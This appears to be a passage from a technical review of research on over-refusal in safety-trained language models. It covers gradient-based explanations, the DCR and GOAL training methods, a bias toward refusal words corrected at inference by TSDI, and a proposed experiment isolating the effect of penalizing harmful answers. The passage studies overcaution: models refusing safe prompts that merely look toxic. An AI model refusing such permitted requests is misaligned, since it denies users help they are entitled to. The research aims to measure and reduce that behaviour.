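*Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces this spread to gradients, building on Ren and Sutherland's work on learning dynamics. For the first token of a response, a small update on prompt $x$ with target $y$ changes the model's predictions for another prompt $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

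$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log probability. $K$ measures how strongly an update on one prompt moves the logits for the other. When $K$ is large, teaching the model to refuse $x$ also teaches it to refuse $x'$.

The paper measured $K$ between 25 toxic prompts, 25 prompts that only seem toxic, and 25 ordinary ones. $K$ was high between the toxic and seemingly toxic prompts and stayed fairly stable throughout refusal training, which suggests that ordinary supervised training does not teach a model to tell them apart.

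The remedy, discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), adds a training stage before normal refusal training. Contrastive training pulls the hidden vectors of similar examples together and pushes those of different examples apart. DCR does this at a middle layer for 250 seemingly toxic prompts and 500 toxic ones, and keeps the later layers frozen.

The next table compares DCR with ordinary refusal training and with a version that adds the seemingly toxic prompts to the supervised data. DCR's training used XSTest's safe prompts, so OR-Bench is the fairer test. Safety is the share of responses to harmful prompts that a classifier judged safe.

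| Model | OR-Bench compliance, ordinary | With added prompts | DCR | Safety, ordinary | Safety, DCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 69% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 53% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

The contrastive stage helped more than just adding the prompts, but it also made some results worse. On Llama, accuracy on the question-answering test OpenBookQA fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge preferred DCR's answers to the ordinary model's only 46% of the time.

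Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why models over-refuse even when the training data include helpful answers to safe but suspicious-looking prompts. For one such prompt, let $g_r$ be the gradient of the loss for a refusal and $g_h$ the gradient for a helpful answer. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient from training the model to refuse harmful prompts. A small step on the harmful prompts changes the log probability of the refusal, minus that of the helpful answer, by about

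$$\eta\,\langle g_r-g_h,\ \bar g\rangle$$

Suppose the inner product with $\bar g$ is 3 for the refusal and 1 for the helpful answer. Both responses become more likely, but the refusal gains three times as much log probability. Chen and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from harmful prompts were also very similar to each other, so they added up along a few directions.

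Their method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the harmful-prompt gradients and removes them from the updates on safe but suspicious-looking prompts. It leaves the updates on harmful prompts unchanged to preserve safety. It also adds a contrastive loss that separates the two kinds of prompt at the final layer. The training set has only 500 examples, 100 of which are safe prompts that models tend to refuse.

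| Llama-2-7B-Chat | OR-Bench, hard subset: compliance | XSTest: compliance | JailbreakBench: safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 26.5% | 80.0% | 96% |
| Supervised | 66.0% | 89.8% | 96% |
| DCR, retrained on comparable data | 73.0% | 90.7% | 94% |
| GOAL without the contrastive loss | 72.0% | 92.0% | 95% |
| GOAL without removing directions | 69.0% | 90.7% | 96% |
| GOAL | 77.0% | 95.1% | 96% |

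Most of the improvement on OR-Bench came from ordinary supervised training that included helpful answers to such prompts. GOAL added another 11 points, and both of its parts contributed. DCR's results look weaker here than in its own paper. It beat supervised training on OR-Bench but did slightly worse on three other over-refusal tests. On Gemma-7B, its XSTest compliance was nine points lower.

Neither DCR nor GOAL penalizes harmful answers, so both papers support the view that refusal examples alone can cause over-refusal. But their explanation doesn't rule out the penalty as another cause. In the equation above, replacing a reward with a penalty changes $G$ but not $K$. If two prompts are similar enough that training the model to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the other, then penalizing a harmful answer to the first can also lower the probability of a helpful answer to the second.

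### A bias toward refusal words

A model can also become more inclined to refuse whatever the user asks. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, measured this by giving models prompts made of random tokens. They first used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness, then used it again to train for safety. For each of the first 20 positions in the response, they computed the average change in logits during the safety stage:

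$$b_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[z_i^{\text{safe}}(n)-z_i^{\text{before}}(n)\big]$$

Here $z_i(n)$ is the vector of logits for all tokens at position $i$ for random example $n$, and $N=500$. Random prompts contain no dangerous request, so ideally safety training would leave their logits unchanged. But the logits of words that tend to begin refusals rose much more than those of other words. This bias was larger when training let the model drift further from its reference model.

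Tran and colleagues then removed nearly 2,000 training examples whose responses opened with such words and repeated the safety training, and a similar bias appeared. This suggests that the model was not just copying stock openings. It is also the best hint in these studies that a penalty may contribute, because lowering the probability of compliant openings must raise the probability of other openings, and refusals are obvious candidates. But the remaining preferred responses may still have declined requests in other words, and no run left out the penalty.

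Token-level safety-debiased inference (TSDI) can correct the bias without more training by subtracting $b_i$ from the logits for each of the first 20 tokens the model generates. The table gives an invented example with only two possible opening words, "Sorry" with a bias of 1.5 and "Here" with a bias of 0.1.

| Request | Logits before correction (Sorry, Here) | Probability of "Sorry" | Logits after correction | Probability of "Sorry" |
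| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 3.0, 2.5 | 0.62 | 1.5, 2.4 | 0.29 |
| Dangerous | 7.0, 1.0 | 0.998 | 5.5, 0.9 | 0.990 |

The correction changes the outcome for the safe request, where the decision was close, but hardly affects the dangerous one. In the experiments, TSDI raised one model's helpfulness win rate against an earlier supervised model from 0.59 to 0.67 while safety stayed high. It helped less with models that had become very unhelpful. Some of their answers no longer opened with a refusal but were still of little use.

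### A three-way test

None of these experiments varies only the penalty and counts refusals of safe and unsafe requests separately. A practitioner could do so with three training runs that share the same starting model, data, refusal training and retain loss. One run has no penalty, one penalizes every token of each harmful answer, and one penalizes only the harmful tokens. A single loss covers all three:

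$$L=L_{\text{refusal}}+L_{\text{retain}}+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1+e^{\,\beta\sum_t m_t\,g_t(y^h)}\Big)\Big]$$

The last term is NPO with a token mask $m_t$, where $g_t(y^h)$ is the change in the log probability of token $t$ in the harmful answer since training began. The term is constant and has no effect on training when every $m_t$ is 0, and it becomes ordinary NPO when every $m_t$ is 1. In the masked run, $m_t$ is 1 only on tokens that a person or another model has labeled harmful. NPO suits this test better than DPO because the penalty can change without altering the reward for refusals.

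| Over-refusal compared with the run without a penalty | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| About the same in both penalized runs | the refusal examples, or over-refusal already in the starting model |
| Higher only with the whole-response penalty | the penalty on benign tokens |
| Higher by the same amount in both penalized runs | the penalty on the harmful content, spreading to similar prompts |
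| Lower in either penalized run | the penalty reduces refusals, perhaps of unsafe requests too |

The last outcome is a real possibility, because DPO on pairs of refusals made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often. The trainer should therefore report refusals of both safe and unsafe prompts. Testing the starting model as well would show how much it over-refused before this training.

Because a mask also weakens the penalty, a fourth run should penalize as many tokens as the masked run does, but choose them at random. The trainer could also adjust $\lambda$ until the penalized runs refuse the same share of unsafe requests, then compare how often they refuse safe ones.

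Detecting small differences takes many prompts and several random seeds. At a refusal rate of 40%, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points on XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 1.3 points on the hard subset of OR-Bench. Testing several checkpoints also helps, because Zhao and colleagues found that refusal rates on XSTest often fell as training continued. None of the test prompts should appear in the training data, and a person should read a sample of the responses, since a search for phrases such as "I cannot" can miss partial refusals.
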